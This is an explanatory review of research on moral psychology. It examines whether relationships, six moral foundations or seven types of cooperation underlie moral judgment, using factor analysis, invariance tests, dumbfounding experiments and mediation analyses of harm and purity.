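*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), a study from Wuhan University, put participants in the position of the victim. In the first experiment, 454 Chinese adults imagined being wronged by their parents, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. In one scenario, the participant did 80 percent of the work and received half the pay. Participants judged their parents least harshly and salespersons most harshly. In the second experiment, 236 students judged violations adapted from Simpson and his colleagues.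 They judged superiors most harshly and parents least harshly, but the averages were close, at 5.61 and 5.37 out of 7.

The third experiment compared 301 Chinese with 273 American participants. The Chinese participants were stricter with superiors, colleagues and salespersons, while the Americans were stricter with parents. This would fit the idea that culture determines how people apply the models, but the paper contains errors. It gives the same confidence interval (−0.34 to −0.13) for two different comparisons, one on the second experiment's 7-point scale and the other on the third's 100-point scale. The interval matches the averages in the second experiment, so the third experiment's interval is probably a mistake. The paper also describes the design of the second experiment in two incompatible ways. The cultural difference needs independent replication.

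Someone's role can even reverse how people judge their actions. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found that when a role requires impartiality, people think better of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative than of someone who helps the relative. A mayor who gives her brother a contract has a relationship with him, but also with the city's other residents. A theory of moral judgment therefore has to explain which relationship counts when several apply to the same act.

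### Whether the evidence requires four models

All these experiments support the claim that relationships affect moral judgment, but none shows that there are exactly four models. Rai and Fiske themselves say the general claim could be true even if the four models were not the foundations of morality. Simpson and his colleagues used one pair of people for each model, so they could not separate the effect of the model from everything else that distinguishes siblings from a customer and a salesperson. The Wuhan results could mostly reflect closeness, since people may forgive their parents more readily than they would a shop assistant.

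Earp and colleagues obtained good predictions with a different list. Their reciprocity function combines much of what Fiske divides between equality matching and market pricing, and they add mating, for which Fiske has no separate model. Their number of functions also depended on their choice to measure a fifth, coalition, but leave it out of the main analysis because it concerns groups and not pairs.

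Earp and his colleagues' failure with reciprocity may favour Fiske. They suggest that they had mixed keeping track of favours, as business partners do, with responding to each other's needs, as friends do. Fiske already separates these, since he would put the friends' behaviour under communal sharing. Mating is harder for him to explain. He can say that cultures decide who may have sex with whom, but Earp and his colleagues found that people expect a great deal of care between parents and children and strongly reject any mating between them. One model of closeness cannot explain both expectations without extra rules.

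The most direct evidence for four kinds of relationship comes from a questionnaire. Zakharin and Bates (2023), in *Relational models theory*, gave its 33 questions to 347 people and found four factors, which are statistical dimensions inferred from answers that vary together. Several questions did not measure the intended factor, so the researchers kept only five for each kind of relationship. The shorter version fitted the answers of 617 people and then those of an independent set of 615. It also required a general factor, associated with how close the relationship was. These results reasonably support four ways of describing relationships, but the participants were not judging right and wrong.

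A better test of the moral theory would focus on equality matching and market pricing, which Fiske separates but Earp and his colleagues do not. The Wuhan scenario about pay is a good starting point, because an equal split satisfies equality but violates proportionality. Fiske should predict that people will accept it more readily from a colleague they treat as an equal than from someone they deal with only commercially. Across all eight scenarios in that experiment, judgments of colleagues and salespersons did not differ significantly, but the published averages do not show the result for the pay scenario alone.

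## What questionnaires show about the number of moral factors

Haidt and his collaborators now list six foundations, Curry lists seven types of cooperation, and Fiske lists four kinds of relationship. Several research groups have tried to check such numbers by asking thousands of people about their moral views and working out which answers go together, mainly through factor analysis.

### How factor analysis works

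Suppose a thousand people say how far they agree with six statements. Three are about suffering, such as "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain", and three are about sexual restraint, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue". People who agree strongly with one statement about suffering tend to agree with the other two, and the same is true of the statements about restraint. But knowing someone's views on suffering hardly helps you guess their views on chastity. Two factors would explain this pattern. Each factor is a dimension on which people differ, and each affects their answers to three of the statements. The researchers have to name the factors themselves, and might call these care and purity.

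A loading measures how closely a statement is related to a factor, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple model, the correlation between two statements that belong to the same factor should equal the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the statements belong to different factors, this product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. With factors that correlate at 0.5, the statements should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

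In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are and which statements belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the grouping in advance, calculate the correlations it implies, and compare these with the correlations in the answers. Confirmatory analysis is therefore the more direct test of a theory's list of moral factors, although it can only compare lists that somebody has thought of.

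Fit indices summarise how closely a model matches the data. The most common in this literature is the comparative fit index, or CFI, which compares the proposed model with a baseline model in which no two answers are related. A CFI of 0.85 means that the proposed model removes 85 percent of the baseline's misfit. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, and ideally 0.95. Other indices measure the error that remains. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a good value is somewhat subjective.

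Measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, comes in three levels:

| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which factor | The number and kind of factors |
| Metric | The loadings | How much people vary on each factor |
| Scalar | The answers to expect from people at the same point on a factor | Group averages |

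An early question about purity shows how scalar invariance can fail. It asked whether it mattered that someone had acted in a way God would approve of. A believer and an atheist might be equally troubled by degrading behaviour, but the believer will probably rate this question higher. A religious group could then score higher on purity without caring more about it.

### Five foundations in the first questionnaire

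That question comes from the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, now called MFQ-1. Half of its 30 questions ask people how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. The other half ask how much they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

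When Graham and his colleagues published the questionnaire in 2011, a model with five factors fitted the answers better than models with one or two. But Curry and colleagues point out that the improvement was marginal and that no five-factor model reached the usual threshold for the comparative fit index (CFI). An exploratory analysis of the same data had suggested only two factors.

Later studies repeated this pattern. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Davies, Sibley and Liu, 2014) tested the five-factor model in a national sample of 3,994 New Zealanders. It compared that model with models of one, two and three factors, and with one that nested the five factors within two broader ones. It reports that the five-factor model fitted reasonably well and "holds in New Zealand". Curry and colleagues cite the same study against the model because the model's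 CFI was 0.83. Both descriptions are defensible, since a model can fit better than its rivals and still leave 17 percent of the baseline misfit unexplained. In other countries, CFI was 0.88 in Italy, 0.78 in Turkey and 0.68 in both Sweden and Korea.

Curry and his colleagues also gave MFQ-1 to 1,042 British adults. The relevance questions produced three factors: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, and a single question about disgust. Among 469 Americans, the questions produced only two factors, with purity joining loyalty and authority. Curry has a rival theory to defend, but other groups found similar results.

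The British data also suggest that some of the questions were poor. Internal consistency measures how closely people's answers to the questions on a scale correlate, and researchers usually want a value of at least 0.70. The value for the three agreement statements about fairness was 0.28. One of the fairness statements is that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Someone could reject that and still care a great deal about cheating.

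MFQ-1 did no better on measurement invariance. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a 20-question version in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed for meaningful comparisons, and Atari and colleagues accept this. In an earlier study of Iran and the United States, Atari and two collaborators found that even the grouping of the questions differed between the two countries. They also had trouble translating a statement that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural".

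Invariance can also fail within one country. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, another set of Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides, lists a study by Davis and colleagues (2016) that found metric but not scalar invariance between Black and White participants, and one by Nilsson (2023) that found a lack of invariance between social classes in Sweden. Butterfill complains that Haidt, Graham and their colleagues have mostly ignored these problems in their reviews.

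Some of these failures damage the theory more than others. If scalar invariance fails, researchers can't compare groups' average scores, but each group may still have five factors. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), for example, found that five factors fitted both Western and non-Western samples better than two, although the loadings differed. The Iranian result is more serious because it concerns how the questions group into factors. Even so, bad questions can hide a real distinction, so a weak questionnaire can't show that there are fewer than five foundations.

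### Six foundations in the second questionnaire

Atari and his colleagues responded by writing a new questionnaire, MFQ-2, and testing it in 25 populations. They started with 116 statements and cut them to 50 in studies of 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave these 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36, six for each foundation. Finally, 1,410 people, mostly Americans, completed both the original questionnaire and MFQ-2, along with other psychological scales.

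The MFQ-2 is a clear improvement, but how well its six factors fit the data depends on how strict the model is. When Atari and his colleagues let every statement load on every factor, the comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.98. In a stricter confirmatory analysis of all 19 countries, it was 0.896, just below the usual minimum of 0.90. In separate analyses of each country, it ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, and only the Emirates and New Zealand reached the minimum.

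The researchers then made 21 adjustments, each allowing answers to two statements about the same foundation to correlate more strongly than that foundation alone would explain. One such pair was the statements about chastity and virginity, which both concern purity. The adjustments raised the average CFI from about 0.86 to 0.89, and eight of the 19 countries now reached 0.90. Most countries had acceptable fit on most of the other indices.

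The researchers' choice of statements also helped the model. They discarded 14 of the last 50 for loading on more than one factor. This is normal when building a questionnaire, since a statement about both loyalty and authority is a poor measure of either. But if many moral concerns overlap, removing the statements that show this overlap will make the factors look more separate than they are. At an earlier stage, with 73 statements, the data had suggested five to seven factors depending on the settings, and the researchers specified six. In a later network analysis, the loyalty and authority statements formed one cluster.

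A closer look at the loyalty statements shows how much a factor depends on what researchers ask:

| Loyalty statement, in brief | Loading on the loyalty factor |
|---|---|
| It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country | 0.83 |
| Children should learn to be loyal to their country | 0.78 |
| Everyone should defend their country if called upon | 0.70 |
| Everyone should love their own community | 0.37 |
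| Everyone should feel proud when someone from their community wins internationally | 0.27 |
| A sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other | 0.10 |

The factor is mostly about patriotism. The statement about sports teams loaded more strongly on authority, at 0.36. In an earlier study of 971 people in India, the United States and Iran, statements about family loyalty were also more closely associated with obedience to parents and respect for elders than with love of country. Loyalty to a nation and loyalty to a smaller group may therefore be separate dimensions, and a researcher who wrote six good statements about each might well find seven factors instead of six. That result would fit Curry's theory, which already separates family from group.

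Purity is similarly narrow in practice. The statements about chastity and virginity loaded at 0.84 and 0.79, and one about unusual sexual fetishes loaded at 0.48. Those about foul language, natural medicines and treating the body as a temple all loaded below 0.30. So the factor mainly measures attitudes to sex, although in the theory purity stems from the avoidance of disease.

Atari and his colleagues tested invariance across the 19 countries with a method that allows up to a quarter of the compared values to differ between countries. All six foundations passed for loadings. For the expected answers, which matter for comparing averages, loyalty narrowly passed, with 24.6 percent differing, and purity failed, with 39.5 percent. The temple statement contributed most to purity's failure.

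### How closely the foundations are related

The new questionnaire supports the split between equality and proportionality well. Their average correlation across the 19 countries was only 0.21, so people who want equal incomes are only slightly more likely than others to want hard work rewarded. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The case for separating loyalty from authority is weaker. In the mostly American sample that took both questionnaires, MFQ-2 loyalty scores correlated at 0.70 with MFQ-1 loyalty scores, but also at 0.67 with authority scores. The gap should be larger if the two foundations were clearly distinct. Care was much easier to separate, because its MFQ-2 scores barely correlated with the MFQ-1 scores for loyalty, authority or purity.

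Atari and his colleagues also predicted how each foundation would relate to three outside measures, and they found support for 17 of their 18 predictions. For instance, people who scored high on care showed more empathy. But they predicted only the direction of each relationship. The intended foundation clearly had the strongest correlation with the outside measure in just eight cases. They expected belief in a just world to correlate with proportionality, and it did, at 0.29, but its correlations with loyalty, authority and purity were all above 0.50.

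The relationships between foundations also differed by country. The researchers treated the six foundations as points in a network and used a program to look for clusters. In Ireland and New Zealand, they found the same two clusters they had found among Americans, one containing care and equality and one containing the other four foundations. In Peru, equality clustered with purity instead of care. In the remaining 16 countries, all six formed a single cluster.

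Authority had the strongest overall connections in 14 of the 19 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Atari and his colleagues see this variety as support for pluralism. It is evidence against the idea that people everywhere organise their values in the same way, but dyadic theorists already expect values to differ between cultures. A monist could even see support in the single cluster found in 16 countries, although six values can be closely connected without being the same.

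Doğruyol and colleagues have since published what Butterfill calls a partial replication of the MFQ-2 results (2024).

### Seven domains in the cooperation questionnaire

Curry and his colleagues modelled their Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire on MFQ-1, using the same two kinds of item, relevance questions and agreement statements. They kept 42 of 154 candidate items, three of each kind for each type of cooperation. They tested the questionnaire in two of their four studies and tested MFQ-1 alone in another. In the last, they gave 137 people both questionnaires again after a month.

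The relevance questions produced the seven predicted factors among 1,392 British adults and again among 469 Americans, and their confirmatory models reached the usual CFI threshold. The agreement statements did less well. They produced seven factors in Britain but only five in the United States, where group loyalty merged with reciprocity, and heroism with deference. Their confirmatory models fell short of that threshold in both countries.

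The same thing happened in Turkey. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that, among 445 participants, the relevance questions fitted well but the agreement statements and the full questionnaire did not. The researchers used only the relevance questions in their next two studies, with 576 people in Turkey and 921 in the United States.

The relevance and agreement questions are supposed to measure the same seven domains, but for fairness and property, people's scores on the two did not correlate even moderately. A model that treated both kinds of question as simple measures of these domains failed in Britain and the United States.

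One explanation is that relevance questions measure people's theories about their own morality. Someone may sincerely say that property is very relevant to right and wrong, then excuse a starving man who steals bread. Haidt's collaborators had worried about this, and added agreement statements to MFQ-1 to get closer to people's actual judgments. If this explanation is right, the evidence for seven domains is stronger when people describe how they judge than when they take a moral position.

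The method of choosing questions also made seven factors likely. Curry and his colleagues found a lot of redundancy among the candidate questions, and kept those that correlated well with others about the same type of cooperation. Three similar questions about any specific topic tend to form a factor. A researcher who wrote three questions about kindness to dogs would probably find a dog factor, but few people would conclude that humans have a separate moral domain for dogs.

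The cooperation questionnaire can't show whether care and purity belong on the list either, because it has no questions dedicated to them. Curry and his colleagues argued from MFQ-1 that care did not form a distinct domain. The MFQ-2 results undermine this argument, because all six care statements loaded between 0.64 and 0.74 on their own factor and hardly on the others. The British and American participants also rated purity as morally relevant, although Curry and his colleagues had predicted they would not.

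### Six factors and one general factor

The same answers can support both a count of six and a count of one. Suppose that six moral factors all correlate with each other at 0.5, and put each on a scale where its variance is 1. If you add up a person's six scores, the variance of the total is the sum of the six variances plus 0.5 for each of the 30 ordered pairs of factors:

6 + 30 × 0.5 = 21

The first principal component is the weighted combination of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. By convention, the squares of its weights add up to 1. Here all six weights are equal, so each is 1/√6 and the component's variance is 21 / 6 = 3.5. The six scores have a combined variance of 6, so this component accounts for 3.5 / 6, or 58 percent. The other five account for about 8 percent each.

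More generally, if there are k factors and every pair correlates at r, the first component carries (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. For six factors this gives:

| Correlation between factors | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 83% |

If six factors all correlate at 0.5, one researcher could describe them as six correlated factors, and another could propose a general factor on which each of the six loads at about 0.71. Since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, the general factor reproduces all 15 correlations exactly, and half of each factor's variance remains specific to that factor. No fit index could show which model is right, because both predict the same answers. Zakharin and Bates faced a similar choice with their relational models questionnaire and used a general factor alongside the four kinds of relationship.

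Real moral foundations are less uniform than this example. A strong general factor is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations between care and the older loyalty, authority and purity scores in the mostly American sample. Such a factor is more plausible in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where even equality and proportionality are positively correlated.

If researchers found a general factor, they would still need to work out what it reflects. Gray might interpret it as a general tendency to perceive harm, but it could also be strictness, religious commitment or a habit of agreeing with statements. Habitual agreement is a particular concern with MFQ-2 because agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises a person's score. Researchers could check for this by adding some statements where agreement shows less moral concern and others unrelated to morality.

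### From differences between people to mechanisms

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, not what happens when one person makes a judgment. The number of factors therefore does not determine the number of mechanisms that produce a judgment, or vice versa.

One mechanism could produce several factors. Suppose everybody condemns only what they perceive as harmful, but some people think nations are fragile and others think sex before marriage damages the soul. If these beliefs vary separately, the statements about country and chastity will form separate factors, even though everyone uses the dyadic template.

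Separate mechanisms could also produce one factor. Eyesight and hearing depend on different organs, but both tend to get worse with age, so scores on tests of the two will correlate in a group that includes young and old people. In the same way, a strict upbringing might strengthen several separate moral intuitions at once.

Factor analysis relies on differences between people's answers, so it would not detect a mechanism that works the same way in everyone. If almost everyone strongly condemns torturing a child, a question about it reveals nothing about how people vary. For this reason, Atari and his colleagues considered dropping statements when nearly all the answers fell at one end of the scale. That makes sense for a measure of individual differences, but it can remove the judgments that people are most likely to share.

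The questionnaires rule out the simplest form of monism about content, in which people differ only in how moral or strict they are. At least in the mostly American sample, you can't predict how much someone cares about suffering from how much they care about loyalty or purity. A monist about mechanism has to explain this, and Gray's best explanation is that people differ in which acts they see as harmful. To support it, researchers would need to ask people separately how much harm they see in disloyal or impure acts, and check whether these ratings account for the separate factors.

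Pluralists have to explain why people who value loyalty so often value authority and purity too. They could plausibly say that the same religious and political traditions teach all three, which would make separate mechanisms look like one factor. But differences in teaching could also make one mechanism look like several. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to change something about a single act, such as how much harm people see in it, and check whether their moral judgment of it changes too.

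## Experiments on wrongs that seem to have no victim

The best-known experiments on perceived harm try to remove all harm from an act. If people still condemn the act when nobody suffers, harm cannot be the only basis of moral judgment.

In 1993, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or taste, as Turiel's theory predicts. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs. Among those participants, how they felt about an act predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it caused harm.

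### Condemning without a reason

Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy (2000) added an interviewer who countered each reason participants gave for condemning Julie and Mark, the siblings they had read about. His main replies were that nobody had been harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

Stanley (2019) reports that 20 percent of participants said at the start that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32 percent said so at the end. Haidt and his co-authors called the others' reaction moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Stanley adds that other taboo stories, such as one about eating a pet dog, have similar effects.

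Participants condemn an act that harms nobody, so pluralists infer that something other than harm must produce the verdict. This inference assumes that the participants themselves saw no harm in the act.

Haidt and Bjorklund later gave half their participants a distracting task. Stephen Butterfill's course notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, quote their finding that this increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgments or how easily they could be persuaded. People seem to need concentration to find reasons, but not to reach a verdict. This is evidence that the verdict is intuitive, but it does not show what the intuition is about.

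People may also have reasons that the interviewer's question does not bring out. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were more often dumbfounded about a harmless but offensive act than about a harmful one, but had less trouble justifying their opinion of the person who committed the offensive act. Someone who can't say what is wrong with the siblings' act may still think it reveals something bad about them.

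### Whether participants believed the story

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) uses a story about a can of tuna to explain what real dumbfounding would require. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna, and her colleague Bernie gives her a can without the label. He tells her that he has researched the brand and that dolphins do not associate with this kind of tuna. Cassie is being unreasonable if she believes him completely, has no other objection and still refuses the can, but not if she privately doubts his research.

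Royzman and his co-authors suspected that Haidt's participants were in the position of a doubting Cassie. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found several parts of the incest story. The students largely accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the sex would be harmless.

People often keep relying on a belief after being told to ignore it. In an older experiment that Royzman and colleagues cite, participants read cases suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. The experimenters then told them that this evidence was worthless, but the participants still judged as if the link were real. A single sentence about how close Julie and Mark feel is similarly unlikely to make people set aside what they believe about incest.

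Participants may also have stopped giving reasons partly because of how they were interviewed. If an interviewer keeps answering that nobody was hurt, a polite participant will eventually stop mentioning harm. In a second study, Royzman and his colleagues got participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, including admitting that they had no reasons, even though the participants still doubted that the act was harmless. The participants later took back that admission.

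The third study used a stricter test, which counted people as dumbfounded only if, in their own judgment, they had no supporting reason. According to Butterfill's notes, 14 participants had no such reason, and only 3 of them disapproved of the siblings. Royzman and his co-authors put the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

These samples are small, and the result depends on what counts as a reason. In earlier studies by Royzman's group, participants had often said that incest is "inherently wrong" or that "you are not supposed to have sex with a relative". Royzman and his co-authors accept such answers as reasons, because someone who believes in duties can think an act is wrong even if it has no victim. Haidt treated bare declarations that the act was "just wrong" as signs of dumbfounding.

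Royzman's classification makes these participants seem more reasonable, but it gives Gray's theory little support. A person who condemns incest because it breaks a basic rule has a reason other than harm. The study is therefore stronger evidence against moral dumbfounding than against pluralism.

### Victims that appear quickly

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) argued that people automatically see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. In one of their five studies, participants rated whether such acts had a victim, and those who had to answer quickly gave higher ratings. If people invented victims only to defend their moral judgments, time pressure should have lowered the ratings.

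Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016) recount in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* that, in the same research, participants also saw suffering in children's faces milliseconds after a cue about a supposedly harmless wrong, such as masturbation.

Both results count against the idea that people mention harm only as a deliberate excuse. But the wrong came before the suffering in these experiments, as in dyadic completion, so a pluralist can say that people condemned the act immediately and then saw a victim almost as quickly.

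### From disgust to condemnation through harm

Schein, Ritter and Gray tried to establish the order with mediation analysis. Many researchers had found that people who are easily disgusted also condemn more. Haidt's explanation is that disgust leads directly to condemnation. Schein, Ritter and Gray propose that perceived harm mediates the link, meaning that disgust goes with perceived harm, which leads to condemnation.

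A mediation analysis splits the link into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here *a* measures how much perceived harm rises with disgust, and *b* measures how much condemnation rises with perceived harm among people with the same level of disgust. Their product is the part of the link between disgust and condemnation that runs through perceived harm, and the direct effect is the rest.

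In Study 1, 169 Americans answered questions about same-sex marriage, about how easily they were disgusted, and about how dangerous they thought the world was. An increase of one standard deviation in disgust sensitivity went with 0.32 more points of condemnation, after adjusting for age and politics. It also went with 0.43 standard deviations more perceived danger, and each of these went with 0.54 more points of condemnation:

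0.32 = 0.09 + 0.43 × 0.54

About 72 percent of the link therefore ran through perceived danger, and the remaining 0.09 was too small to distinguish from zero. The other two studies gave similar results:

| What participants judged | Participants | Total effect of disgust | Part through perceived harm | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 169 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Religious and antireligious statements, such as "God does not exist" | 145 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
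| 16 disgusting acts without an obvious victim | 169 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

In the last study, most of the remainder (0.18) ran through how weird the acts seemed.

These effects are substantial, but the measures used in Study 1 favoured the harm explanation. The questions about danger didn't mention marriage. One asked whether chaos and anarchy might erupt any day now, and someone who agrees with that may not think gay marriage harms anyone. The disgust scale was also much less reliable than the danger scale, with an internal consistency of 0.67 against 0.94. When two related measures are used together to predict the same thing, the less reliable one tends to show a weaker effect, even if what it measures matters just as much.

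In the study of religious statements, Schein and colleagues ran the same analysis with anger in place of harm and found that anger also mediated the effect. Anger carried 0.45 of the total effect of 0.72, nearly as much as the 0.52 that harm carried, yet few people would conclude from this that anger is the single basis of morality.

### Why mediation cannot settle the direction

A more basic problem is that the formula gives much the same answer even when perceived harm plays no part in the judgment. Suppose Haidt is entirely right, so that disgust produces condemnation and people then see harm in whatever they have condemned. If disgust correlates with condemnation at 0.5, and condemnation correlates with perceived harm at 0.8, then disgust correlates with perceived harm at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because the two are connected only through condemnation.

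A researcher who does not know this treats harm as the mediator. On standardised scales, *a* is 0.4, and the usual regression formula gives the other two values:

b = (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.71

direct effect = (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.21

The part that seems to run through harm is 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.29, or 57 percent of the total. If perceived harm followed condemnation more closely, with a correlation of 0.9, the apparent share would be 76 percent, higher than the 72 percent in Study 1, even though harm causes nothing in this population.

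Schein and her co-authors expected that if disgust led directly to condemnation and harm came afterwards, adding harm to the analysis would leave the link between disgust and condemnation largely unchanged. In the example, it cuts the link by more than half.

They also tested a reverse model, in which harm led to disgust and disgust to condemnation, and found that it explained little. This model swapped harm and disgust but still put condemnation last. They did not test the order a pluralist proposes, which is disgust, then condemnation, then harm.

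This problem is worse for supporters of the dyadic theory, because Schein and Gray hold that perceived harm and condemnation increase each other. If so, a harm rating is partly a cause of the verdict and partly a result of it, and *b* combines the two effects.

Schein and her co-authors acknowledge that mediation is not strict causal evidence, and they also cite experiments. In one, telling participants that an act had caused others to suffer made them condemn it strongly. This shows that harm can cause condemnation, which pluralists accept. They also cite a meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin (2015), who combined the published experiments that induced disgust by means unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell. The effect of disgust on moral judgment was not statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

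The meta-analysis is a problem for the view that feeling disgusted by an act makes people judge it wrong, but pluralists don't have to hold that view. People could condemn an act because they judge it degrading, whether or not it disgusts them, just as they can condemn theft without feeling angry.

### Harm and impurity in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, 2,944 American adults took part in five preregistered experiments. In the first four, participants read about someone called John or Jane, who either followed or ignored social distancing rules. They rated how harmful and dangerous, how disgusting and gross, and how immoral the behavior was. In the fifth experiment, John went running in a park with or without a face mask.

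| What participants judged | Share of the effect through perceived harm | Share through perceived impurity |
|---|---|---|
| The person's actions | 39% | 14% |
| The person's character | 32% | 21% |
| Actions, with separate ratings of harm to self, others and society | 53% | 10% |
| Character, with the same separate ratings | 53% | 7% |
| Running without a mask | 43% | 20% |

Harm mattered more than impurity in all five experiments, but impurity also contributed in each. The experiments that asked about harm to self, others and society are the most informative, because Gray could otherwise argue that ratings of impurity reflected perceived damage to society. Impurity still contributed after participants had rated that damage directly, though less than before.

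This is only modest support for pluralism. Ratings of harm and impurity correlated at more than 0.8, so their separate contributions are hard to estimate. The researchers also shortened their scales after collecting the data for the first four experiments, although they planned the shorter version in advance for the fifth. Disease is also an unusual case, because the same feature makes a crowded room both disgusting and dangerous. The researchers suggest that disgust at infection may be an unconscious perception of harm. Finally, they randomly assigned participants to read about good or bad behaviour, but not to perceive harm or impurity, so the direction of causation remains uncertain.

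### Injustice as a rival to harm

*Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* (Piazza, Sousa and colleagues, 2018) criticizes how Gray's group measures harm. Words such as "harmful" and "cruel" often imply that an act is wrong. If participants use them that way, ratings of harm and wrongness will correlate partly because the words overlap in meaning.

They also point out that people accept a great deal of suffering. Many approve of jailing violent criminals, fighting a war of self-defence or running painful vaccine tests on animals. In their view, people condemn a harmful act when they also see injustice in it, which usually means that someone has selfishly ignored other people's interests.

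To test this, Piazza and colleagues measured harm by asking whether an act caused someone pain or reduced someone's wellbeing. They measured injustice by asking whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest. Participants also rated how impure the act was, how disrespectful to an authority and how disloyal to a group.

In the first study, 155 Americans described a wrong they had recently seen or heard about, most often stealing or killing. Injustice (0.48 on a standardised scale) and harm (0.29) both predicted how wrong they thought it was. Impurity, disrespect and disloyalty did not reliably predict this.

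People rarely run into incest or treason, however, so the later studies used ten prepared stories, two for each of Haidt's five foundations. In one, a woman kicks a dog because she doesn't like it. In others, a woman burns her country's flag in private, or eats her dog after it has died naturally. The participants were 206 Americans who judged how wrong the acts were, 251 Americans who judged how "morally wrong" they were, and 414 Greek students. These figures show how much each rating added to the prediction across all ten stories:

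| Rating | Americans, "wrong" | Americans, "morally wrong" | Greeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Impurity | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Disrespect | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Disloyalty | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Injustice was the best predictor in every group, followed by impurity. The results for sibling incest are the most damaging to harm-based monism. Harm added almost nothing in any of the three groups (between −0.01 and 0.07), while impurity was the strongest predictor in all of them (between 0.42 and 0.66).

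Piazza and Sousa also reject the idea that injustice is the single basis of morality. That idea would suit contractualists such as Baumard, who hold that every wrongdoer takes too much or gives too little. In a post for SPSP, Piazza and Sousa write that when people condemn consensual incest, it is unlikely to be because they think it unjust. They describe their results as evidence for pluralism, but not for Haidt's version, because some of his foundations added little. Haidt could answer that an average over ten stories hides what matters in two of them, since disloyalty predicted the first American group's judgments of both disloyal acts.

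A reviewer pointed out that "unjust" is close in meaning to "wrong", the same objection Piazza and his colleagues had raised against "harmful". When they repeated the analysis without the word "unjust", injustice still predicted judgments better than harm did, but impurity now predicted them slightly better than injustice in both American groups.

Participants may likewise use "impure" for anything they find vile. Schein and her co-authors cite a finding by Gray and Keeney (2015) that people rate abuse as more "impure" than bizarre sexual acts that researchers had chosen as examples of impurity.

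Gray could also object that Piazza and his colleagues define harm too narrowly. A participant who thinks incest corrupts the siblings' souls, or weakens the family as an institution, might not say that it "caused someone pain". The question about wellbeing would capture some of these concerns, but probably not all. In Fitouchi and Nettle's 2025 experiments, participants expected people who indulge in bodily pleasures to become more likely to cheat. Someone with that worry has a future victim in mind, whom a question about pain would miss.

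### Whether purity is one thing

Gray and his colleagues take a different approach in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, arguing that purity can't be a separate basis of moral judgment because there is no such thing as purity in general. In articles published between 1990 and 2019, they found about nine understandings of it, from respecting God to avoiding gross food. Researchers have used the term for selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing mismatched clothes.

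They explain this variety by how psychologists arrived at the concept. Most concepts, such as "dog", group things by a shared feature, but purity, they argue, groups wrongs that lack obvious harm between people. A category defined by what its members lack is bound to be a mixture, like the category of things that are not cats. They call purity a "contra-chimera", after the biological term for a mixture of genetically different tissues.

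Gray and his colleagues separate four claims about purity and assess each:

| Claim | Their assessment of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Purity is important in moral rhetoric | Strong |
| Concern for purity varies between cultures | Ambiguous |
| Purity is a coherent psychological construct | Relatively little |
| Judgments of purity depend on a distinct mechanism | None that is good |

Schein and her co-authors accept that people talk about purity sincerely and often. The dispute is about what this talk reflects. To support their view, they cite a correlation of 0.87 between ratings of harm and impurity.

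A pluralist can answer that moral foundations theory predicts the variety of impure acts, since culture can extend a foundation beyond its original triggers. Disgust at rotten meat could spread to forbidden sex and blasphemy, even though the three have little in common on the surface. This reply works only if the same process still handles all three, which a pluralist would have to show.

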